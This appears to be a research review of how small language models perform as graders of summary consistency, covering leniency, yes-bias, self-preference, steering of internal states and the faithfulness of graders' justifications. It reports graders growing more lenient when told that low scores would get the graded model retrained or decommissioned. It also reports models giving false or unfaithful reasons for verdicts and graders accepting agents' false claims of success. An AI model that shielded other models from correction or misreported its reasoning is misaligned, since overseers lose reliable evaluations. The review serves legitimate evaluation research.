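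The researchers compared four prompts, ranging from a bare 45-token request to 301 tokens of guidelines with examples. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with humans about equally well under all four, and slightly better under the detailed ones. The other graders agreed with humans less as the instructions grew, perhaps because they could not follow so many at once. Most of the smaller models were also sensitive to the order of the accepted answers. Llama 2-Chat 7B, for example, changed its verdict on the answer "Granite City" (a name for Aberdeen) when only that order changed.

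A lenient grader can still put systems in roughly the right order. Thakur and colleagues compared each grader's ranking of the nine answering models with the human ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo both scored 0.98, and Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 0.94. Searching each reply for an accepted answer, without a language model, gave 0.99.

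The ranking was easy because the answering models differed widely, with human marks from 56% to 91.5%. Llama 2-Chat 7B could not separate close competitors. It gave both the pretrained and the chat version of Llama 2 7B a mark of 80.5%, while the humans gave them 62.5% and 56%. Its high correlation also depended on the task, where it had a list of accepted answers to compare against and its verdicts helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On news summaries, where its J was only 0.008, it could hardly have ranked systems.

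### Newer small models

The most direct evidence on current small models comes from scientific claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) tested three of them on 2,035 claims, each given with the five most relevant sentences from a source document. The models had to label each claim "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". To allow comparison with a pass-or-fail grader, "Support" counts as a pass in the table and the other two labels count as rejections.

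| Grader | Supported claims passed | Claims without enough evidence passed | Contradicted claims passed | Overall false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 63% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 74% | 6% | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 82% | 17% | 38% | 20% |

All three discriminated far better than the small models on summaries, with a J of 0.60 for Qwen3 8B, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 for Mistral 7B. These three had a shorter text to search and only one claim to check. They differed mainly in which way they erred. Qwen3 8B almost never passed an unsupported claim but rejected more than a third of the supported ones. Mistral 7B made both kinds of error at nearly equal rates. Qwen3 8B came first in the study's ranking largely because it was best at telling contradiction from missing evidence, a distinction that doesn't matter to a team that only wants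 to know whether a claim passes.

Some features of the test could have encouraged strictness. The prompt told the models to answer "Support" only if the evidence clearly supported the claim, and "Not Enough Evidence" gave them a natural choice when in doubt. The five sentences may also have lacked the relevant passage. On the claims used for tuning, the search found at least one relevant sentence 94% of the time, so a few rejections probably happened because the search missed the evidence. All three models read the same sentences, so such misses don't explain the differences between them.

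The third and fourth columns are harder to compare with each other because every contradicted claim came from one dataset and every claim without enough evidence came from another. The higher false acceptance rates for contradicted claims may therefore reflect the dataset rather than the kind of error.

Two of the same models were much more permissive when judging ordinary conversation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested how well models detect hallucinations in real exchanges between people and chatbots. Mistral-7B missed 72% of them and Llama 3.1 8B missed 51%. The models were also not very reliable when they did flag a hallucination. Mistral-7B was right 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was right 54% of the time.

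How the evidence is presented can also affect how strict a grader is. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) tested Starling-LM-7B, an open chat model from 2023, on HaluEval's summaries. Their procedure broke the check into smaller questions and drew the relevant facts from the article before asking the model to judge. When the facts were given as triplets such as (Star Wars, was released in, 1977), the model caught 81% of the faulty summaries but passed only 43% of the good ones. When they were given as short prose passages, it caught 69% and passed 62%. The model leaned towards rejecting summaries in both cases, but much less with prose.

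The same study included a specialised verifier, HHEM, which erred the other way, passing 79% of the good summaries but catching only 32% of the faulty ones. HHEM gives the whole summary one score, and Zhang, Wang and Meng argue that when only one or two sentences were wrong, the many accurate ones kept that score high.

Models that mark maths answers also differ in which way they err. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, concludes that models used as verifiers generally lean towards accepting. In one of its examples, a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its counterexample, the 7-billion-parameter reward model AceMath-7B-RM, passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to spot than a model's natural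 mistakes.

### The writer and the prompt

A grader's error rates also depend on which model's work it is grading. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model grade answers from all 15 without seeing the solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The graders caught the errors of weak models much more often than those of strong ones. They rejected more right answers when problems were hard, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

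If the same holds for summaries, a false acceptance rate measured on an older summariser's output will understate the rate for a newer one. The newer system will make fewer errors, but the grader will accept a larger share of them. Zhou and colleagues studied only problems with a definite answer, so applying their finding to summaries is an extrapolation.

Prompt wording can push some small graders toward accepting or rejecting answers. Laddha and colleagues added a short role description to the prompt when their graders marked answers against a known solution. A "lenient" role, which asked for partial credit and forgiveness of errors, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6% when it gave an immediate verdict. A "strict" role lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length first. They think the lenient role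 led Llama 3.1 8B to accept wrong answers and the strict role led Phi-4-mini to doubt right ones, but they report only overall accuracy for these runs. The lenient role lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B by only 0.1 points on immediate verdicts.

Phi-4-mini's result shows that telling a lenient grader to be strict can make it reject more often without making its rejections more accurate.

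### How common leniency is

Most language models tested as graders are lenient, including 16 of the 17 models on FactCC and 17 of the 22 on *SummExecEdit*. In the trivia study, ten of the 11 graders, all but GPT-4 Turbo, gave higher average marks than the human annotators. *OSReward* (2026) also found leniency in models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest graders. The graders relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed attempts that ended with a claim of success.

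The pattern is less regular among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The table gives both error rates for tests where they can be calculated, with P_+ as a common measure of leniency.

| Grader | Task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | P_+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Summaries (*SummExecEdit*) | 89% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia answers | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
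| MPT-7B-Chat | Summaries (FactCC) | 58% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | Scientific claims | 20% | 18% | 0.53 |
| Starling-LM-7B, prose | Summaries (HaluEval) | 31% | 38% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | Summaries (*SummExecEdit*) | 27% | 62% | 0.30 |
| Starling-LM-7B, triplets | Summaries (HaluEval) | 19% | 57% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scientific claims | 8% | 26% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries (*SummExecEdit*) | 13% | 80% | 0.14 |
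| Qwen3 8B | Scientific claims | 3% | 37% | 0.08 |

Mistral-7B never leaned towards rejection in these tests, and it was also lenient on the trivia answers. Llama 3.1 8B was strict with summaries and claims but lenient with trivia. The tasks differed in both material and wording, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. Qwen3 8B was the strictest, but that result comes from a single study with a cautious prompt. A team therefore can't infer from a model's name, size or record on another task whether the model will pass too many faulty summaries or reject too many good ones.

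## Why a small chat model passes a faulty summary

To pass a faulty summary, a grader has to miss the error and then default to a passing verdict. Some proposed causes, such as a habit of answering "yes", would explain only the default, while others, such as long sources, would explain the missed error. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between judgement errors, which come from limited knowledge or reasoning, and judgement biases, which come from features unrelated to quality, such as length or a confident tone.

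Llama 2-Chat 7B probably missed errors mainly because nobody had trained it for this task. A similar model improved a lot after such training. Its default verdicts fit a yes-bias better than any alternative, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they asked it about the same summaries in two opposite ways.

### Yes-bias

Reversing the question separates yes-bias from the other reasons a grader might pass a faulty summary. A grader with a yes-bias answers "yes" both to "Is it consistent?", which passes the summary, and to "Does it contain errors?", which rejects it. A grader that is lenient or overlooks the error passes the summary both times.

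Llama 2-Chat 7B seems biased towards answering "yes", since it favoured the affirmative answer both when it flagged nearly every reply in *HalluDial* and when it passed many wrong trivia answers. But the tasks and prompts differed, so something else could explain why it flagged most replies in one task and passed many wrong answers in the other.

Survey questions provide a more controlled test. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave survey questions to nine models, including the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, and collected 50 answers to each question. They rewrote 176 neutral questions to invite agreement. For example, one question asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided, and the rewritten version asked "Wouldn't you agree" that it was more united. The rewriting moved Llama 2-Chat 7B's answers towards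 agreement by an average of 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Scrambled letters and typos moved its answers more, by 5.5 to 12 points.

Another of their tests resembles reversing a grader's question. In 40 pairs, one question asked whether something should be allowed and the other asked, in effect, whether it should be forbidden. A consistent respondent says "Yes" to one question in each pair, or 50% of the time overall. Tjuatja and colleagues report D, the percentage of "No" answers to the first question minus the percentage of "Yes" answers to the second. The average share of "Yes" answers follows from it:

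average share of "Yes" = (100 − D) ÷ 2

For the pretrained Llama 2 7B, D was −60.35, so it answered "Yes" 80% of the time. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, D was −7.05, so it answered "Yes" 54% of the time, which could easily be chance with only 40 pairs. The chat model had no clear yes-bias on survey questions, so its preference for "Yes" in *HalluDial* must have depended on the task or the prompt. The pretrained model's 80% could instead reflect a preference for the letter A or for the first option, because "Yes" was always option A and the models replied with a letter.

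Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 3,394 English questions about legal texts. Each question appeared in several wordings. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a clause. Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that the models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement.

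Braun's own counts do not support this. The table converts them into the share of negative verdicts, such as "void".

| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" (negative = "no") | "Do you disagree?" (negative = "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

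The "agree" and "disagree" columns are both higher than the neutral one for every model, whereas a pull towards "no" would raise the "agree" column and lower the "disagree" column. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with the number of negative verdicts on the neutral question, although answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" is a positive verdict.

The counts suggest that yes-or-no questions made all five models more negative. All of them except GPT-4o also seem biased towards answering "yes", which would explain why the last column is the highest. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to the two opposite questions at similar rates, 67% and 59%, so it may have partly failed to register the "dis" in "disagree". Reversing the question can't distinguish a bias towards "yes" from a failure to register the reversal.

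When Braun asked "Is this clause valid?" instead of offering a choice between two options, Llama 3.1 8B's share of negative verdicts rose from 14% to 41%. This shift may help explain why the model was strict with summaries and scientific claims.

A yes-or-no answer also combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the three in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models and 20 moral dilemmas. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer, and each component's contribution varied by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". Yes-bias therefore depends on the model and prompt, and it can't be assumed for small models in general.

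*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) described the effect of a question's framing on graders as still largely unexplored. *JudgeSense* found that graders' verdicts on factuality were very stable when the prompt was reworded, but its rewordings kept the meaning the same, which is an easier test than reversing the question.

### Word overlap

A summary that copies most of its words from the source can look well supported even if one small change has reversed its meaning. If graders rely on shared wording, they should miss more errors in near-copies than in paraphrases.

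In a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues, ChatGPT passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of six test sets but did much worse at catching inconsistent ones. Most of the summaries in those five sets stay close to the wording of the article. In the sixth, XSumFaith, the summaries are more freely worded, and ChatGPT rejected many more of them. The comparison only suggests that close wording makes ChatGPT more likely to pass a summary, because the test sets also differ in which systems wrote the summaries and what mistakes they made.

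In one of the paper's examples, an article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of the income of a company called Radio Rentals. The summary left out "half of", and ChatGPT accepted it as consistent. When ChatGPT saw the same summary next to a correct one, it chose the correct one and named the missing proportion. Although both summaries shared nearly all their words with the article, comparing them allowed ChatGPT to detect the omission.

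Small models may depend on wording more than large ones. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with the same prompt, which described five types of error. The table shows their balanced accuracy on news summaries from systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, which mostly copy from the source, and from systems trained on XSum, which reword it more.

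| Grader | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| ChatGPT | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 71.1% |

The two small models were close to chance on the near-copies and somewhat better on the reworded summaries. The three larger models did about equally well on both. Reliance on overlap would produce this pattern, but the CNN/DailyMail summaries are also longer on average, which makes an error harder to find. Llama 3 8B was an exception on SummEval, one of the CNN/DailyMail sets, where it scored 64.4%, higher than on either of the two XSum sets with separate scores. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether the small models passed the near-copies or rejected them.

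Llama 2-Chat 7B gave almost every summary in a test the same verdict, so word overlap with the source explains little about its verdicts. A grader that relied on overlap would judge near-copies differently from freely worded summaries.

### Small edits in long sources

To catch a wrong number, a grader has to find the sentence in the source that gives the right number and compare the two numbers. If this search is the obstacle, shorter texts should help. GPT-4 did better on SummEdits when the verified summary made the relevant details easier to find.

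An earlier version of the research on error types, *Identifying Factual Inconsistency in Summaries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024), tested this on Llama 2-Chat 7B using DiaSumFact, a set of 475 summaries of everyday conversations and meetings. Each grader judged the whole summary at once, or judged a few sentences at a time and rejected the summary if any part failed. The table shows balanced accuracy.

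| Grader | Whole summary | A few sentences at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 53.7% | 63.2% |
| ChatGPT | 58.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | 70.1% | 76.6% |

Splitting the summary raised the scores of the three strongest models by 6 to 10 points. Llama 2-Chat 7B's score fell slightly, which could be noise. In repeated tests, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points for whole summaries and 1.6 for parts.

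Source length can't be the main reason Llama 2-Chat 7B fails. The sources in DiaSumFact average only about 190 words, and the model also failed Kadous's test, where the source was a single sentence. Shortening the source can help a grader only if it can already compare two short statements.

Length does matter for stronger graders. ChatGPT judged whole summaries less accurately as documents and summaries grew longer. Judging the summary in parts raised the correlation between its scores and human scores from 0.20 to 0.46 on official reports averaging 3,900 words, for which the researchers first picked out the most relevant sentences.

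### Tuning for agreeable answers

Llama 2-Chat 7B's final training used the preferences of human raters, and people often prefer agreeable answers. Such training might make a model less likely to criticise. If so, a chat version should pass more faulty summaries than its pretrained version, and it should pass them however the question is worded.

No study seems to have compared the pretrained and chat versions' false acceptance rates on summaries. The survey experiments show no consistent effect of tuning. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the invitation to agree shifted the pretrained version's answers by 1.9 points and the chat version's by 1.1. At 70 billion parameters, the chat version shifted more, by 11.1 points compared with 7.3 for the pretrained version. Solar, another model tuned from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, shifted by 18.5 points. However, Tjuatja and colleagues asked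 for opinions, and a model that readily agrees with opinions can still check facts strictly.

*HalluDial* is stronger evidence against this explanation, at least for Llama 2-Chat 7B. The model flagged almost every reply, which it would not have done if it avoided criticism.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues define sycophancy in graders as preferring answers that agree with or flatter the user, even when those answers are wrong. Most research on it doesn't address plain consistency checks, which contain no user opinion to agree with. Sycophancy could arise if the prompt revealed that the user had written the summary or hoped it would pass.

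Graders can also become more lenient when the prompt states how their verdicts will be used. *Context Over Content* gave three graders 1,520 responses from tests of safety and quality, and changed only a sentence about the consequences of the scores. The graders were more lenient when that sentence said that low scores would lead to the retraining or decommissioning of the model that wrote the responses. The experiment did not compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show that training for agreeable answers caused the leniency, but it does give teams a reason to leave such information out of the prompt.

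### Self-preference

A grader may give higher marks to text that it or a related model wrote. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested this with 20 graders on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. The graders came from several model families, and the same models also wrote summaries.

These graders did not answer a question. Each calculated how probable the summary was, given the source:

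score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₘ log pₘ

Here p₁ is the probability that the grader assigns to the first token of the summary, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The weights w are usually equal. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so a score based on its probabilities favours its own writing.

The graders tended to favour summaries from their own model, especially when the writer and grader were the same size and had the same training on summaries. This bias was stronger when the graders compared the summary with the source alone than when they compared it with a human-written reference summary. Consistency checks usually have no reference summary, so they are more vulnerable to this bias. Some graders also favoured longer summaries, which complicates comparisons between writers.

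It is unclear how far this applies to chat models that answer "yes" or "no", because a verdict need not follow the probability of the text. Self-preference can't explain Llama 2-Chat 7B's scores, because people, ChatGPT or older summarisers wrote the summaries in all four tests. Self-preference is a greater risk for a team that uses the same model, or two versions of it, to write and check summaries.

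### Size or training

A model with 7 billion parameters may be too small for the task. Xu, Su and colleagues tested this by training a Llama 2 7B model to check summaries. They used FRANK (news), DiaSumFact and CONFIT (summaries of everyday chats), training on 80% of the documents and testing on the rest.

Each training example contained a document, a summary and the correct verdict. In 28% of the 2,918 examples, the model also learned to write out a stronger model's reasoning before the verdict. This reasoning came from GPT-4 for DiaSumFact and from ChatGPT for the other sets, and the researchers kept it only where it led to the correct verdict. Training all of the model's parameters on six GPUs took about two hours without the reasoning and five with it.

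The table shows balanced accuracy. For the last column, the researchers trained the model only on conversations and then tested it on news.

| Grader | News | DiaSumFact | Chats | Average | News, trained on conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, whole summary | 46.4% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 55.8% | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT, a few sentences at a time | 55.4% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% | 61.4% |
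| Llama 2 7B, trained on verdicts | 58.9% | 76.6% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on verdicts and reasoning | 62.5% | 75.2% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 54.7% |
| The same model, reasoning before its verdict | 57.1% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 50.7% |

On familiar material, the best version beat ChatGPT by 12.9 points when ChatGPT was prompted to judge the whole summary, and by 6.5 when it was prompted to judge each sentence. Most of the gain came from the labelled examples, and the reasoning added about 2 points. The model did best when it was trained on reasoning but gave its verdict immediately. Writing out its own reasoning first lowered its score by 9 points, perhaps because too few training examples included any.

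Training helped more than extra size. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored about 75% on the part of DiaSumFact kept for testing. Llama 2-Chat 70B, with ten times as many parameters but no special training, scored 53.7% on DiaSumFact when it judged whole summaries. ChatGPT scored 57.6% on the test part and 58.9% on the full set, so the test part was not noticeably easier.

The results are less reliable than they look, partly because the familiar test had only 246 summaries. Its news portion contained about 35, of which roughly five were faulty. The training and test summaries also came from the same collections, so the model could have learned what faulty summaries there tend to look like instead of learning to check summaries against their sources.

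The test on unfamiliar material gives some reason to suspect this. The trained model's lead over ChatGPT's whole-summary prompt shrank to 3.3 points there, and the sentence-by-sentence prompt beat the trained model by 6.7 points. About 25 of the 175 news summaries were faulty, so a different verdict on one of them would change balanced accuracy by 2 points. Different verdicts on two faulty summaries could therefore erase the 3.3-point lead, so it is too small to show that the skill carried over from conversations to news.

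The later version of the research has stronger evidence. Xu, Su and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on about 16,000 labelled summaries from ten datasets and 100,000 artificial examples. They tested it on 1,033 summaries from four other datasets, although these, like the training data, broadly covered news and conversations.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 62.4% |
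| ChatGPT, prompted | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on labelled summaries | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with error types and artificial examples added | 75.4% |

Training brought the small model level with GPT-4o. The human labels alone accounted for 11 of the 13 points it gained. But on one set of XSum summaries, it scored 67.7%, while GPT-4o scored 74.1%.

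These results show that models of this size can learn the task. Size still matters, because without training on the task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 12 points higher than the 8-billion one. A larger model is more likely to have picked up the skill from general training, while a small one may need examples of the task. It is unclear whether Llama 2-Chat 7B lacked the skill or had some of it but failed to use it when prompted. The training studies also report only balanced accuracy, so they do not show whether training mainly reduced false acceptances or false rejections.

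Training can also reduce biases directly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained graders on pairs of answers in which the worse one had a misleadingly appealing quality, such as a confident tone. The graders became less biased and largely kept their general ability.

### Inside the grader

Irrelevant cues still affect the verdicts of language models used as graders in 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve bias tests on five current models. The median model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

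Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the source of such biases in the internal states of three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. The researchers had the models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without a cue that should not affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. When the cue changed the score, they compared the internal numbers for the two versions. They used the differences to calculate a typical direction of change, v, for each type of bias.

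They then altered the numbers h at one layer while the model was working:

h′ = h + αv

The value of α sets the size and sign of the change. With a positive α, the model scored an ordinary answer as if the cue were present. With a negative α, it scored an answer with the cue much as it had scored the original. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction can therefore control the bias, although the researchers acknowledge that the model may normally produce the same bias in another way.

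The internal numbers also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. A predictor that used them reached an AUC of 0.82 on three sets of questions it had not seen, while one that used only the text reached about 0.63. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Unlike an error in a summary, the cues in this study left the content of the answers essentially unchanged. The experiments therefore explain how a default verdict can shift, but they don't show whether a grader that passes a wrong number represents the error internally. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to pairs of summaries that differ in one fact and looking for differences inside the model when it gives both the same verdict.

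## What the justification is worth

A grader's justification can misstate the source, fail to support the verdict, or give reasons that played no part in producing it. A reader who has the source can spot a misstatement or a weak argument. Finding out what produced the verdict takes an experiment, because a model can give the same reasons no matter how it reached the verdict.

Researchers who checked justifications by hand found that most small models from 2023 gave wrong reasons even when they correctly rejected a faulty summary. The researchers did not check the reasons models gave for accepting a summary, which make up most of a lenient model's justifications.

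### A false reason for passing

The following example is constructed. A grader reads the passage about the Harwick bridge, in which engineers found cracks in two supports, and a summary that gives the number as five. It passes the summary and writes:

> The article supports every detail. The council voted to close the Mill Road bridge to lorries. Engineers found cracks in five of the bridge's supports in March.

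The last sentence is false, but it supports the verdict. If the article had said five, the summary would be consistent. The month, which appears in the article but not in the summary, makes the justification more convincing. A user who hadn't read the article would have no reason to doubt it.

If the grader had written only that the council voted to close the bridge to lorries, the justification would have been true but too weak to support a pass, since it leaves out the cracks. Neither version shows why the grader passed the summary, because a grader with a yes-bias could have produced the "yes" first and then written whatever facts fitted.

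In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) measured separately whether a justification was true and whether it supported the answer. They gave four large models 250 questions about short invented passages. One passage included the facts that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question was who hangs out with a student. A good justification repeats those two facts, so a program could check every reply. The models gave either the justification or the answer first.

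| Model | Written first | Correct answers | True justifications | Justifications that support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Justification | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT | Answer | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | Justification | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3 | Answer | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | Justification | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT | Answer | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
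| text-davinci-002 | Justification | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When they gave the answer first, all four models wrote justifications that supported it more often but were true less often. InstructGPT's justifications supported its answers 95% of the time, but barely half were true. A justification that supports an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

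However, a false justification was a useful sign that the answer was wrong. When InstructGPT gave its answer before its justification, either the answer was right and the justification true, or the answer was wrong and the justification false, in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett therefore went through the model's five most probable answers and chose the first whose justification matched the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

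The filter depended on exact matching, which rarely works on ordinary prose. For a harder set of questions, the researchers estimated truth from shared words. They scored each sentence of a justification as

score = words that also occur in the best-matching paragraph ÷ words in the sentence

and gave the whole justification its lowest sentence score. This helped to identify unreliable answers, but Ye and Durrett call it a weak signal. In the constructed example, ten of the 11 words in the false sentence about the cracks occur in the article, so it would score 0.91.

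### Wrong reasons for right rejections

Laban and colleagues had annotators label more than 3,600 justifications from 16 of the 17 models they had tested on planted errors in news summaries. In every case, the model had correctly rejected a faulty summary. The annotators, who did not know which model had written a justification, labelled it entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated or incorrect. Their agreement on a sample of about 200 was 0.72 (Cohen's kappa).

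Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard gave correct justifications more than half the time. Nine of the 16 models did so less than 10% of the time. MPT-7B-Chat, the open model closest in size to Llama 2-Chat 7B, reached 21%. It rejected about 42% of the faulty summaries, so it caught the error and explained it correctly in roughly 9% of them (0.42 × 0.21).

A model can correctly reject a summary for the wrong reason, as happened with a summary that referred to Mary Berry as "he". Alpaca-13B rejected it on the grounds that the article did not mention Berry announcing a departure from the show, but the article does report this. An editor who trusted this justification would have deleted a true statement instead of correcting the pronoun. LLaMA-13B supported its rejection with an irrelevant and inaccurate quotation from the article about the programme's move to Channel 4. Claude 1.3 identified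 the pronoun error but also reported a second error that did not exist.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more accurate than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct justifications. OpenAI's davinci-003 and MPT-7B-Chat gave correct justifications at similar rates (24% and 21%), but when they failed, davinci-003 was more likely to give no reason and MPT-7B-Chat was more likely to give a plausible false one. Laban and colleagues consider a missing reason less harmful because it cannot mislead anyone.

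In another experiment, each model had to look for one kind of error and ignore the rest. The five kinds were equally common, so if a model ignored the instruction and flagged anything that seemed wrong, about 20% of the summaries it flagged would contain the requested kind. The share was 18% to 24% for MPT-7B-Chat, depending on the kind of error, and only 20% to 31% even for GPT-4. A report of a wrong date from one of these models was therefore little more than a sign that something in the summary might be wrong.

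Tang and colleagues ran a smaller check on unedited summaries of interviews and council meetings. For each of six models, they took 20 sentences that both the model and a human annotator had marked as inconsistent. Three of the researchers then compared the model's reasons with the annotator's. Four open chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters gave correct reasons for 40% to 60% of the sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 50% and GPT-4 for 80%. With only 20 sentences per model, a difference of 10 or even 20 points between two models could easily be due to chance. Human reasons were otherwise a fair standard, because annotators who flagged the same sentence agreed on the reason more than 95% of the time.

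The 80% for GPT-4 covers only the errors it caught. GPT-4 passed 69% of the faulty sentences about an interview's main topic, so it caught and correctly explained only about a quarter of the errors there. The researchers did not assess its reasons for passing faulty sentences. That omission matters more for a lenient small grader such as Mistral-7B, which passed 89% of the faulty summaries in *SummExecEdit*.

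### Whether asking for reasons improves the verdict

Tang and colleagues tested whether asking graders for reasons makes them more careful. They asked for either "Yes" or "No" alone, or the same answer followed by a brief reason. The graders judged one sentence at a time, and a summary failed if any sentence did. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over four groups of summaries. Agreement is Cohen's kappa between three runs of the same prompt on the council meetings, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

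| Grader | Balanced accuracy, verdict only | Balanced accuracy, with reason | Agreement, verdict only | Agreement, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 56.3% | 50.1% | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-33B | 52.5% | 54.8% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| WizardLM-13B | 56.0% | 57.6% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| WizardLM-30B | 53.5% | 56.2% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.6% | 62.0% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

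The open models, all from 2023, scored between 51% and 59% on every group when they gave only a verdict. Asking for a reason lowered Vicuna-13B's average by 6 points and raised the other three models' averages by 2 or 3. The average across all six graders barely changed.

Repeated verdicts became less stable, especially those of the two 13-billion-parameter models. Vicuna-13B's agreement with itself, measured by kappa, fell to zero. This could mean that its verdicts matched no more often than chance, but kappa can also be near zero when a grader gives almost every text the same verdict. Vicuna-13B's balanced accuracy of about 50% fits either explanation. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their replies. A temperature of 0 would make the verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

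A language model writes one token at a time, so a reason written after the verdict cannot have helped produce it. Any change in the verdicts must have come from the request for a reason, which Tang and colleagues suggest made the task more complex.

They also asked for the reason first in a small trial, and performance did not change. The replies still tended to open with the verdict, "consistent" or "inconsistent", and give the reasons afterward. Asking for the reason before the answer does not ensure that a model reasons first, unless it has been trained to do so, as recent reasoning models have.

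Laban and colleagues report contradictory results on whether models do better giving their verdict before or after the evidence. They write that 8 of 12 models did better with the verdict first, but their table shows the opposite for 10 of the 12, including GPT-4, which scored 85.7% when it reasoned first and 78.0% when it gave its verdict first. Most of the small open models were not part of this comparison because the longer prompts exceeded their input limits.

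### Reasons that omit what changed the verdict

Researchers can test whether a justification reflects the real cause of a verdict by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt. If the verdict changes too, that detail was a cause, and an accurate justification would mention it.

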